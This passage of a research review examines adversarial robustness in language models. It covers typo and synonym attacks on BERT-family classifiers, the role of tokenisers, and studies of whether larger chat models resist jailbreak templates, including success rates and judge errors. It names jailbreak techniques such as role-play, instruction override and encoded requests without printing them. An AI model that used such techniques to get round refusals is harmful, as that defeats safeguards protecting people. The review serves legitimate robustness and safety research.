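The models did not converge when Tao and colleagues replaced random characters. The shared training roughly halved the spread between the models' curves, but the spread was still more than four times as wide as it was for deleted words. Tao and colleagues attribute the remaining differences mainly to the models' tokenisers.

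## How much does tokenisation matter?

BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet split text by different rules, so a gap in robustness between two of them may come from the tokeniser rather than the parameter count. Tokenisation can't explain why DistilBERT was slightly easier to attack than BERT in most tests, because the two share a tokeniser.

### How one wrong letter breaks up a word

Vitorino and colleagues give an example of a typo attack on a review that says a film "manages sweetness largely without stickiness". Changing "without" to "wlthout" took the classifier from 83% confidence in "positive" to 74% confidence in "negative". "Without" expresses no feeling of its own, but "stickiness" becomes a complaint if the classifier doesn't recognise the word before it.

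Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the method behind RoBERTa's tokeniser, shows most clearly how one letter can do this. To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single symbols, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large text collection, merges it into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. The tokeniser then applies the same merges to new text. Suppose the list includes these six, which are invented for illustration:

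1. t + h → th
2. o + u → ou
3. ou + t → out
4. w + i → wi
5. wi + th → with
6. with + out → without

Six merges turn the letters of "without" into a single token. In "wlthout", the first three merges still work, but the fourth needs an "i", and the last two depend on the fourth. This leaves four tokens: w, l, th and out. The model then gets four vectors that it learned mostly from other words, instead of one vector that pretraining tuned to "without".

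RoBERTa's version starts from bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so it can represent any text.

**WordPiece**, which BERT and DistilBERT use, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it picks the merges that make the training text most probable. To split a new word, it takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, then the longest that matches what is left. In the same invented example, it would produce w, -l, -th, -out. The hyphens mark pieces that continue a word. These pieces have their own vectors, so "-out" and the word "out" are different tokens.

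SentencePiece, which ALBERT and XLNet use, treats a space as an ordinary character. Both models use its Unigram method, which gives every vocabulary entry a probability and chooses the split whose probabilities have the highest product. If "without" has a probability of 0.001, "with" 0.004 and "out" 0.005, the tokeniser keeps "without" whole, because 0.004 × 0.005 is 0.00002. The misspelling "wlthout" has no entry, so the tokeniser has to split it into several fragments.

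Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, give real splits for another typo:

| Tokeniser | Method | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | WordPiece | doctor | doc, -tro |
| GPT-2 (also used by RoBERTa) | Byte-level BPE | doctor | doct, ro |
| Llama 3.2 | BPE | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| ByT5 | Single bytes | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |

Tao and colleagues found that, across five tokenisers, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

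### The film-review results, grouped by tokeniser

In the five-model film-review study, the results of the typo attack follow the tokeniser at least as well as they follow size.

| Model | Tokeniser | Parameters | Misclassified after typos | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | WordPiece | 110M | 50% | 1.58 |
| DistilBERT | WordPiece | 66M | 50% | 1.64 |
| RoBERTa | Byte-level BPE | 124M | 50% | 1.82 |
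| ALBERT | SentencePiece | 12M | 80% | 1.70 |
| XLNet | SentencePiece | about 110M | 90% | 1.62 |

Size fits ALBERT's result but not DistilBERT's or XLNet's. The tokeniser fits all five.

However, this grouping was made after the results were known, so it is much weaker evidence than a prediction. Even if tokenisers made no difference, the two SentencePiece models would have the two highest rates one time in ten. The study may have used only ten texts per model. ALBERT and XLNet also differ from the other models in design and pretraining.

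Larger tests don't suggest that SentencePiece is especially weak against typos. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests of the same typo attack, BERT and ALBERT were within about two points of each other. Tao and colleagues compared nine models that judge whether sentences have similar meanings. Only one of them, GTR-T5, uses SentencePiece, and its tokeniser broke up damaged text more than WordPiece did. Its score still fell more slowly than any of the others' when random characters changed, so breaking text into more pieces doesn't necessarily make a model less robust.

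Tao and colleagues found that tokenisers matter in general. Under random character changes, the spread between all nine models' curves was 14.2%, but it was 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups whose models shared a tokeniser. Models in the same group often share a pretrained design as well, so the tokeniser may not explain the whole difference.

### Changing only the tokeniser

Altıntaş and colleagues removed most of these confounders by training 14 language models with the same architecture, mix of training text and number of steps, but different tokenisers. Tokens that appeared in several vocabularies started with the same vectors. Each model had about a billion parameters, not counting its vocabulary tables.

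The test consisted of easy multiple-choice questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", which native speakers of five languages had altered in various ways. The "noise" category includes typos, wrong keys, and missing letters or spaces. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model lost. It includes two extra models of other sizes that use Llama 3.2's tokeniser.

| Tokeniser | Method | Model size | English noise | Other languages |
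|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | Its own | 1B | 10% | 18% |
| XGLM | SentencePiece (Unigram) | 1B | 12% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | Byte-level BPE | 1B | 14% | 21% |
| ByT5 | Single bytes | 1B | 14% | 18% |
| Multilingual BERT | WordPiece | 1B | 18% | 22% |
| Aya | BPE | 1B | 19% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 | BPE | 300M | 20% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 | BPE | 1B | 15% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 | BPE | 7B | 9% | 14% |

On English noise, the model with XGLM's SentencePiece tokeniser did better than those with GPT-2's and multilingual BERT's, the reverse of the film-review pattern. The gaps are too small to prove much, because three training runs that used Llama 3.2's tokeniser and differed only in random seed lost between 9% and 14% of their accuracy. The paper also gives two figures for one of these models, 9% and 15%. Here too, the ranking depends on whether the metric is the share of accuracy lost or the accuracy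 that remains. TokenMonster's model lost the smallest share, but it fell from 88% to about 79% on the English questions, while the 1B Llama model fell from 100% to about 85%.

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser affects robustness more than parameter count does. Averaged over all types of change, losses ranged from 17% to 27% across the 14 tokenisers but only from 22% to 26% across the three sizes. But that average includes changes such as decorative characters and mathematical formatting, and they note that noise was an exception. On English noise, going from 300 million to 7 billion parameters reduced the loss by 11 points, while the best and worst tokenisers were 9 points apart. For typos, size therefore seems to matter at least as much as the tokeniser, though that gain required a 23-fold increase in size.

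Other results also suggest that size helps against random typos. When Altıntaş and colleagues tested Alibaba's own Qwen3 models on noisy English text, performance fell by 12% for the 0.6-billion-parameter version and by at most 4% for versions with 4 billion or more. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that larger models stayed more accurate as the number of damaged tokens rose to 16, on questions that each model had answered correctly before the damage.

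However, the larger models' next-token probabilities were no more stable, as in the tests on French text described earlier. Tao and colleagues measured how much random character changes shifted these probabilities, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. Among Qwen2.5 chat models, the shift grew from 0.306 at 3 billion parameters to 0.362 at 72 billion.

The tokeniser also changes the parameter count. XGLM's vocabulary has 256,008 entries, so at Llama 3.2 1B's width of 2,048, its input and output tables together contain about 1.05 billion parameters, compared with about 1 million for ByT5's 259 entries. The XGLM model therefore has roughly twice as many parameters as the ByT5 model, yet their losses on English noise were almost the same.

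### Models that read characters or bytes

If fragmentation is the problem, a model that reads one character at a time should handle misspellings better. Tao and colleagues tested this by giving CANINE, a character-level encoder, the same final training as BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. When they replaced 10% of characters at random, CANINE kept 70% of its original score, while the others kept 49% to 55%. When they deleted 10% of words, all four kept 85% to 90%, so CANINE's advantage was specific to damaged spelling. DistilBERT kept about as much of its score as the larger BERT and RoBERTa.

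This noise is severe, since at that rate about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one wrong character. CANINE's architecture and pretraining also differ from BERT's, so its tokeniser may not explain the whole gap. Training can help without a new tokeniser. When Tao and colleagues included misspelt sentences in BERT's final training, BERT kept 59% of its score, up from 52%.

The evidence for byte-level models is weaker. In the 14-model comparison, the model with ByT5's tokeniser lost 4% on English spelling and grammar mistakes, the smallest loss, but its loss on English noise was close to the 15% average. It also needed 4.4 tokens per English word, compared with fewer than two for the others, which makes it slower to run. Among newer models that learn to group bytes into larger units, BLT-1B lost 6% on English noise, but Bolmo-1B lost 23%, more than any of the 14.

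These tests all used random or hand-made errors, and an attacker who searches for the most damaging typo may do more harm. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) warn that reading characters or word pieces makes a model more vulnerable. One possible reason is that a model with a fixed list of whole words treats every unknown misspelling alike, so trying another typo in the same word doesn't help the attacker. A character-level model receives a different input for each typo, so the attacker can try several and keep the most damaging. Pruthi and colleagues recommend putting a separate word-recognition model in front of the classifier to restore the intended words.

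### Does the tokeniser affect synonym attacks?

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, studied whether examples that fool one model also fool another. They trained 63 classifiers, mostly small recurrent and convolutional networks, and attacked each on 1,000 texts per dataset. They used two attacks that replace words with synonyms, PWWS, which chooses replacements greedily, and GA, which evolves a population of altered texts. They then tested 500 successful examples from each model on the others.

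The baseline is the transfer rate between two copies of the same model with different random starts. The table shows how many percentage points below this baseline the transfer rate was when the two models differed in one respect.

| Difference between the models | PWWS, AG News | PWWS, film reviews | GA, AG News | GA, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
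| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Capacity (number of layers) | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Tokenisation had the largest effect and capacity the smallest in all four columns. But these figures measure how similar two models' weaknesses are, and two models can be equally easy to attack through different weaknesses. The comparison also used words, characters and a combination of both, and treated BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT as one group, so it can't separate WordPiece from SentencePiece. "Capacity" meant one to six layers in small networks.

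The results give another reason to distrust attacks borrowed from other models. On AG News, PWWS examples made on word-based models fooled character-based models only about 22% of the time, compared with 39% for examples made on other character-based models.

BERT-Attack could be unfair in a different way, because its replacements come from BERT's vocabulary. When it replaces a word that is a single token for BERT, the new word is also a single token for BERT and DistilBERT, but RoBERTa, ALBERT or XLNet may have to split it. That could make the attack more effective against those three. But BERT's suggestions might also be especially effective against models built from BERT.

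Li and colleagues' own results show no clear bias towards BERT. On IMDB, their accuracy figures imply a success rate of 87.5% against BERT-base, 87.4% against BERT-large and 88.6% against a recurrent network that reads whole words. They didn't attack RoBERTa, ALBERT or XLNet.

The results from Yang, Dan and colleagues described earlier allow a rough check on ALBERT, because BAE also takes its suggestions from BERT and TextFooler doesn't. If BERT's suggestions worked unusually well against BERT, ALBERT's advantage over BERT should be larger under BAE than under TextFooler. Instead, it shrank from 10.6 points under TextFooler to 9.3 under BAE on AG News, and on SST-2 a 1.7-point advantage became a 3.1-point disadvantage. Differences between training runs could explain shifts this small.

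A shared vocabulary also can't explain why BERT-base did worse than DistilBERT in Rai and colleagues' test, since both models use the same vocabulary as the attack.

### How to isolate the tokeniser

Yuan and colleagues attacked small networks that differed only in whether they read words or characters, but their comparison of tokenisers covers only how well the examples transferred. None of these studies ran fresh attacks on otherwise identical models with WordPiece, BPE and SentencePiece tokenisers and compared the success rates. Such an experiment could go as follows:

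1. Build a WordPiece, a BPE and a Unigram vocabulary of the same size from the same text. Ready-made tokenisers won't do, because they also differ in vocabulary size and in how they treat spaces, capitals and accents.
2. Pretrain the same encoder design with each one, at three or more sizes and with several seeds. CharacterBERT, which keeps BERT's layers but builds each word's vector from its letters, could serve as a fourth version.
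3. Fine-tune every model on the same film reviews, then run a typo attack and a synonym attack separately on each.

If SentencePiece is the reason for ALBERT's 80% and XLNet's 90%, the Unigram models should be the easiest to fool with typos at every model size, and the gap should shrink or disappear under the synonym attack. If parameter count is the reason, the success rate should fall as models grow, whichever tokeniser they use.

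In a simpler test that needs no pretraining, researchers could force the tokeniser to split the correctly spelt word "without" into pieces and compare the effect on BERT with that of the typo "wlthout". If splitting the correct word did as much damage as the typo, fragmentation would be to blame, but if it did little, the problem would be the wrong letter.

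## Are larger chat models harder to jailbreak?

An attack on a classifier exploits the words that its decision depends on, while a jailbreak targets a chat model's learned refusal. Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly in safety training, from examples of refusals and feedback on their answers, because pretraining alone doesn't reliably teach them to do so.

Safety training is therefore itself a cause of robustness. Size could still matter, because a larger model may learn more from the same safety examples. But if the larger models in a comparison also had newer or more careful safety training, that training might explain their greater robustness. Larger models also understand disguised requests better, which could help them either recognise such requests or carry them out.

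In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked people to provoke harmful replies from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew, but plain language models and models that were only prompted to behave well showed no trend with size. These models are long out of date, but the Qwen2.5 chat models that Howe and colleagues attacked with GCG also became more robust with size.

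### Twelve models and 400 requests

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested twelve chat models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 harmful requests, 80 in each of five categories: cybercrime, misinformation, fraud, harassment, and topics close to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It received the requests first in plain form, then wrapped in jailbreak templates that others had published.

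An automatic judge counted a reply as a success if it complied with the request. Pal also recorded replies as incoherent if they neither clearly refused nor clearly complied.

| Model | Parameters | Set-up | Plain | Wrapped | Odds multiplied by | Incoherent | Wrapped minus incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | local, 4-bit | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18.1 | 31.1% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | local, 4-bit | 8.8% | 51.2% | 10.9 | 12.3% | 38.9% |
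| Qwen2.5 | 72B | hosted | 1.8% | 12.6% | 7.9 | 1.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | local, 4-bit | 16.0% | 65.6% | 10.0 | 24.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | local, 4-bit | 10.6% | 53.8% | 9.8 | 17.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | hosted | 3.4% | 17.4% | 6.0 | 2.1% | 15.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | local, 4-bit | 16.8% | 65.2% | 9.3 | 21.6% | 43.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | local, 4-bit | 4.8% | 25.4% | 6.8 | 9.2% | 16.2% |
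| Mixtral 8x7B | 47B | hosted | 6.0% | 41.0% | 10.9 | 5.8% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | hosted | 1.8% | 12.0% | 7.4 | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not public | hosted | 2.0% | 13.4% | 7.6 | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | hosted | 1.8% | 9.4% | 5.7 | 0.6% | 8.8% |

In both families, wrapped requests succeeded much less often on larger models. As model size increased, the success rate fell from 71% to 51% to 13% for Qwen2.5 and from 66% to 54% to 17% for Llama.

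Two models don't fit the pattern. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini has 3.8 billion parameters but complied with only 25% of wrapped requests, less than half the rate of the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters and complied with 41%. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters, about 13 billion, for each token. By that count, it falls between the 7B and 70B models in both size and robustness. But it was also the oldest model in the test, so weaker safety training is just as likely an explanation. DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, and it was one of the most robust.

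Phi-3.5-mini's lead varies with the subject. On cybercrime, it fulfilled 30% of wrapped requests, while Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled 53%. On weapons-related topics, the rates were 27% for Phi-3.5-mini and 25% for Qwen2.5-7B, a gap well within the margin of error for 80 requests.

Pal also compared two models' internal activity when they refused and when they complied. In Phi-3.5-mini, the two kinds of activity were 6.8 standard deviations apart on plain requests and 4.0 apart on requests wrapped in templates. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the distance fell from 1.6 to 0.4. The wider separation may help explain why Phi-3.5-mini resists jailbreaks so well for its size, but the two models also differ in training, and Phi-3.5-mini is more than seven times as large.

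### Do larger models resist the jailbreak itself?

A larger model could refuse more requests placed in a jailbreak template because it is better at recognizing harmful requests inside the template, or because it is more likely to refuse the same requests without one. To distinguish these explanations, Pal compared each model's results with and without the template.

Whether smaller models are more sensitive to templates depends on how one measures the change. Wrapping raised the success rate against Qwen2.5-0.5B by 59 percentage points and against Qwen2.5-72B by only 11, so the small model seems far more sensitive. As a ratio, however, the small model's rate rose sixfold and the large model's sevenfold. Neither measure is fair, because both depend on the starting rate. A rate near zero can't rise by many points unless the model's refusals collapse, and the small model's starting rate of 11.8%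 can't rise more than 8.5-fold before it reaches 100%.

Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, avoid the ceiling. For Qwen2.5-0.5B they rose from 0.118/0.882 ≈ 0.13 to 0.708/0.292 ≈ 2.4, an 18-fold increase. For Qwen2.5-72B they rose from 0.018 to 0.144, about eightfold. Pal reports the natural logarithm of this multiplier, called the log-odds shift:

s = ln(wrapped odds / plain odds)

The shift was 2.90 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2.06 for the largest. Across all twelve models, it ranged from 1.7 to 2.9. It averaged 2.33 in the smaller half and 2.00 in the larger half, a difference of 0.33 (95% interval about 0 to 0.7).

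Even that difference may come from the judge. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes. The true rate is then

(measured rate − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01)

For Qwen2.5-72B, this lowers the plain rate from 1.8% to 0.9%, while the wrapped rate stays near 13%. The odds multiplier therefore doubles from about 8 to 16. Across all twelve models, the corrected shifts average 2.59 for the small models and 2.56 for the large ones, so the difference nearly disappears.

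Pal assumed these error rates rather than measured them, but they show how easily a judge's mistakes could distort the comparison. Wrongly counting just 2% of failures as successes would be enough to explain every plain success against the best models.

Most of the larger models' advantage was already present on plain requests. The templates raised every model's odds of failure by a broadly similar factor. The models ranked almost the same on plain requests as on requests wrapped in templates, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A developer who tests only plain requests will usually pick the most robust model but badly underestimate how often it fails under attack.

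### The largest drops coincide with a change of set-up

Pal ran every model with up to 7 billion parameters locally, with its weights rounded to 4 bits, and used a hosting service for every larger one. Both steep falls, from 51% to 13% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 17% in Llama, occur at the switch from local to hosted models.

A hosting service may filter harmful requests or replies. It also applies its own settings for choosing each next word, which can change how often a model refuses. Pal points out that the decisive check would be to run the same model with and without the hosting service, which the study did not do. The Llama comparison also mixes model generations, since the 70B model belongs to an earlier generation than the two small ones.

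Comparisons among the local models avoid the hosting problem. The attack success rate fell from 71% to 51% between the two smaller Qwen2.5 models and from 66% to 54% between the two smaller Llamas. Both drops are larger than chance variation in the choice of 400 requests would explain. But in the compression studies, 4-bit rounding tended to weaken refusals more in small chat models than in larger ones, so it may exaggerate these drops too.

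Incoherent replies are a more serious problem, because the smallest models produce many of them. The judge sometimes counted an incoherent reply as a success if it contained fragments of harmful content. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the successes and the incoherent replies add up to 101.9% of all replies, so at least 1.9% were counted as both.

As a stress test, Pal assumed that the judge had wrongly counted every incoherent reply as a success, and subtracted them all. The average success rate was then about 40% for the five small models other than Phi-3.5-mini and about 16% for the large models. Pal concludes that judge error alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

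However, the same subtraction removes the trend among the local Qwen2.5 models, leaving the 0.5B model at 39.7% and the 7B model at 38.9%. It also shrinks the Llama gap from 12 points to 4.5. The remaining gap is mainly between local and hosted models, where size and set-up can't be separated. The assumption behind the subtraction is deliberately harsh, and the truth probably lies between the two sets of figures.

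Phi-3.5-mini's result also changes under the stress test, falling to 16.2%, close to the 70B Llama's 15.3%. Phi-3.5-mini was the only local model known to always pick the most probable next word, while the Qwen2.5 and Llama models picked at random among likely words.

### How judges distort the comparison

One person rechecked about 80 replies per model and agreed least with the automatic judge on the most vulnerable models. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Across the twelve models, the correlation between kappa and the wrapped success rate was −0.96. The judge therefore made more mistakes on small models, but kappa doesn't show whether those mistakes made the models look more or less vulnerable.

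A crude scoring method can create a false difference between models of the same size. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, first scored replies with a fixed list of refusal phrases. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters, seemed to fail on 16.8% and 40.8% of prompts. But the list matched only straight apostrophes, so a refusal containing "can't" with a curly apostrophe could count as a successful attack. When a language model judged the content of the replies instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

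Language-model judges can also give different verdicts on the same reply. When Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, the measured jailbreak success rate fell by 12 to 24 points. That drop isn't the error rate of a single verdict, because a reply that a judge calls harmful nine times out of ten has only a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance of being called harmful all ten times.

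They also found that using the larger of two judge models lowered the measured success rate further, and that the extra drop grew with the size of the attacked model, reaching 20 points for one with 70 billion parameters. The choice of judge can therefore create part of an apparent size trend. The experiment used only ten requests, so the size of that effect is uncertain. Random variation between verdicts disappeared when Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge to always give its most probable answer, but a judge can still be consistently wrong.

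### Avoiding a refusal is not the same as giving harmful help

A chat model can fail to refuse without helping the attacker. It might misunderstand the request, reply with general advice, or agree to help and then write something useless. A very small model may do this often because it doesn't know enough to give dangerous instructions. A larger model that complies less often could still give more dangerous answers when it does comply.

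Niloy and Rahaman's main experiment shows how much the definition matters. They tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 250 prompts each. The prompts used direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, attempts to override the model's instructions, and encoded or otherwise disguised text. The judge labelled a reply "harmful" if it gave usable harmful content and "partial" if it gave some, but with heavy caveats or missing details.

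| Model | Parameters | Harmful or partial | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Mistral | 7B | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Of all replies, 29.1% were rated harmful or partial, but only 2.6% were fully harmful. Niloy and Rahaman counted both as successful attacks and found a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and success rate, so larger models tended to be more robust. They conclude from the p-value of 0.12 that size does not predict robustness, but that conclusion is too strong. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about ±0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a real trend.

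Under the narrower definition, which counts only fully harmful replies, the same calculation gives a rank correlation of about +0.32, so larger models look slightly less robust. This isn't significant either, and it rests on very few replies (one for Llama 3.1, three for the smallest model and seven for the largest). Still, the direction of the trend depends on what counts as harm.

Phi-4 judged the replies and was also one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own replies. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet systematically compared its ratings with human ones, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm than Phi-4 did.

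### Why studies of size disagree

Pal's steep trend conflicts with an influential earlier result. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. According to Pal's summary, they found no link between size and robustness within model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters per model, and argued that training data and procedure matter more than size.

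Pal suggests four reasons for the conflict. HarmBench includes attacks that search for a prompt that works, whereas Pal used fixed templates. Pal's smallest models are far smaller than most of HarmBench's. The Llama models Pal tested come from two generations. The settings for choosing each next word also varied in Pal's test but were fixed in HarmBench.

The range of model sizes can't fully explain the disagreement, because Pal's Qwen2.5 results drop most between 7 and 72 billion parameters, almost exactly the range where HarmBench found no effect. The type of attack might explain it, but so might the switch from local to hosted models.

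Surveys of small chat models generally find the larger ones harder to jailbreak. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* covered 63 small models and found large differences between families. Pal found that, in one family, a 1.6-billion-parameter model was about four times as easy to attack with direct requests as a 12-billion-parameter one. The Phi-3 family was among the better-protected models in the 63-model survey, which suggests that Phi-3.5-mini's good result is not just due to Pal's set-up.

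Pal also cites *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025), in which Yi, Cong and colleagues found that most small models were weaker than large ones. Size and safety were more closely linked under jailbreaks than under direct requests. In Pal's data, the gap between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-72B similarly grows from 10 percentage points on plain requests to 58 on wrapped ones, though much of that growth comes from measuring in percentage points, as the log-odds comparison showed.

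Larger models can also be easier to jailbreak. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used GCG to attack models distilled from DeepSeek, and Pal reports that the success rate rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. Howe and colleagues also used GCG, but its success against Qwen2.5's chat models fell with size, so the choice of attack method can't be the only reason for the disagreement. The two groups of models were trained differently, which is a likely cause, though the studies may also have differed in how long they ran the attack and how they judged replies.

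Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?*, also found larger models easier to attack, but they did not test refusal. Their prompts contained an example of bad behaviour and instructions to imitate it. The eight tasks included choosing a false answer, agreeing with a wrong sum, judging an immoral act acceptable, and revealing private information that appeared earlier in the prompt. Among what they call the base versions, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, the attacks' average success rate rose with size in every model series that had more than one size.

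Better reading and instruction-following would produce that result. For instance, a model has to find the right phone number in the prompt to reveal it, so a weak model that gives the wrong number looks safe. *Bigger Is Safer*, described earlier, found that larger models usually tolerated more mislabelled examples, but its prompt didn't tell the model to copy the errors.

Mo and colleagues also compared base models with their fine-tuned versions, which have the same number of parameters. Falcon and Mistral became easier to attack after fine-tuning that mainly taught them to follow instructions, while Llama 2 and MPT, whose fine-tuning included safety data, became harder to attack.

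### The same safety training at three sizes

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need to give models of different sizes identical safety training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, although size was not their main subject.

Chang and colleagues took small language models that another group had pretrained on one data recipe (a particular selection and filtering of text). Each size had three pretraining runs with different random seeds. They gave four copies of each model the same safety training, using a different seed for each copy, which produced twelve chat models per size. Each chat model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A model's average vulnerability is the share of its coherent replies that the judge did not label as refusals.

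| Size | Average vulnerability | Range over twelve models | Prompts refused all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 0.78 | 0.75–0.81 | 0.0% |
| 300M | 0.70 | 0.64–0.78 | 0.7% |
| 1B | 0.49 | 0.46–0.52 | 11.6% |

Every 1B model was less vulnerable than every 300M model. All of them were trained on the same safety examples, so differences in safety data can't explain the trend. The simplest explanation is that the larger models learned to refuse more reliably from those examples.

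The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger models also pretrained for longer: about 69,000 steps for the 1B models, compared with 45,000 for the 300M models and 37,500 for the 150M models. All three sizes are also tiny by 2026 standards, and the trend may not continue at 70 billion parameters.

Another weakness is that the judge overcounted non-refusals in an audit of the 1B models. People classed 30% of a weighted sample of replies as non-refusals, while the judge classed 55% that way. The judge identified nearly all the real non-refusals, but only 53% of the replies it labelled as non-refusals were. Correcting for this lowers the average vulnerability of the 1B models across all 25 data recipes in the study from 0.528 to 0.278. Even the corrected figure counts harmless compliance as a failure to refuse. The audits did not cover the smaller models, so the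 judge's errors could make the size trend look steeper or shallower than it is.

### How much do models of one size vary?

The paper's main experiment kept model size fixed at 1B parameters. Chang and colleagues took models pretrained on 25 data recipes, with three pretraining runs per recipe, and gave each the same safety training with two seeds. The corrected average vulnerability of the resulting 150 chat models ranged from 0.21 to 0.36.

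| Source of the differences | Share of the variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% |
| Seed used in safety training | 19% | 11–37% |

About half of the variance therefore came from two sources of chance, the pretraining run and the order of the examples in safety training. The intervals are too wide to rank the three sources with confidence. With a second judge, the shares were 23%, 49% and 28%, which puts the pretraining run ahead of the data.

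Chance matters when comparing sizes because companies usually release only one model at each size. On the judge's scale, a single model's vulnerability typically lay 3.4 points from the average for its data recipe. As with fine-tuning seeds, this makes gaps of up to about 10 points between two such models unsurprising, even when the data and the safety data are identical. If larger commercial models vary as much, the 12-point gap between Pal's two small Llamas is only slightly larger than chance could produce, while the 20-point gap between the two small Qwen2.5 models is much larger, at least before subtracting incoherent replies.

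Chance also affects which jailbreaks work. Chang and colleagues measured how closely pairs of models matched in their vulnerability to each prompt. The correlation was 0.984 for models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the safety-training seed, 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models trained on different data. The best of 91 jailbreak templates for one model was also the best for 67% of models from the same run, but for only 27% of models from another run on the same data. A template chosen because it works well on one small model may therefore be a poor test of a larger one, even if both were trained on the same data.

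In another experiment, Chang and colleagues kept the model size at 1 billion parameters and replaced the original safety examples with the same number from other public collections, including the same number of refusals of harmful requests. Average vulnerability on the main data recipe fell from 0.49 to 0.25, although they had expected it to rise. This drop was slightly larger than the one between 300 million and 1 billion parameters.

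Part of that fall may come from the judge, since 76% of the non-refusals it reported for the new models were correct, compared with 53% in the earlier audit. Correcting each set of models' scores using its own audit would leave a much smaller difference, roughly 0.26 against 0.19. But vulnerability also fell for the models retrained on the two other data recipes, from about 0.52 to between 0.36 and 0.38.
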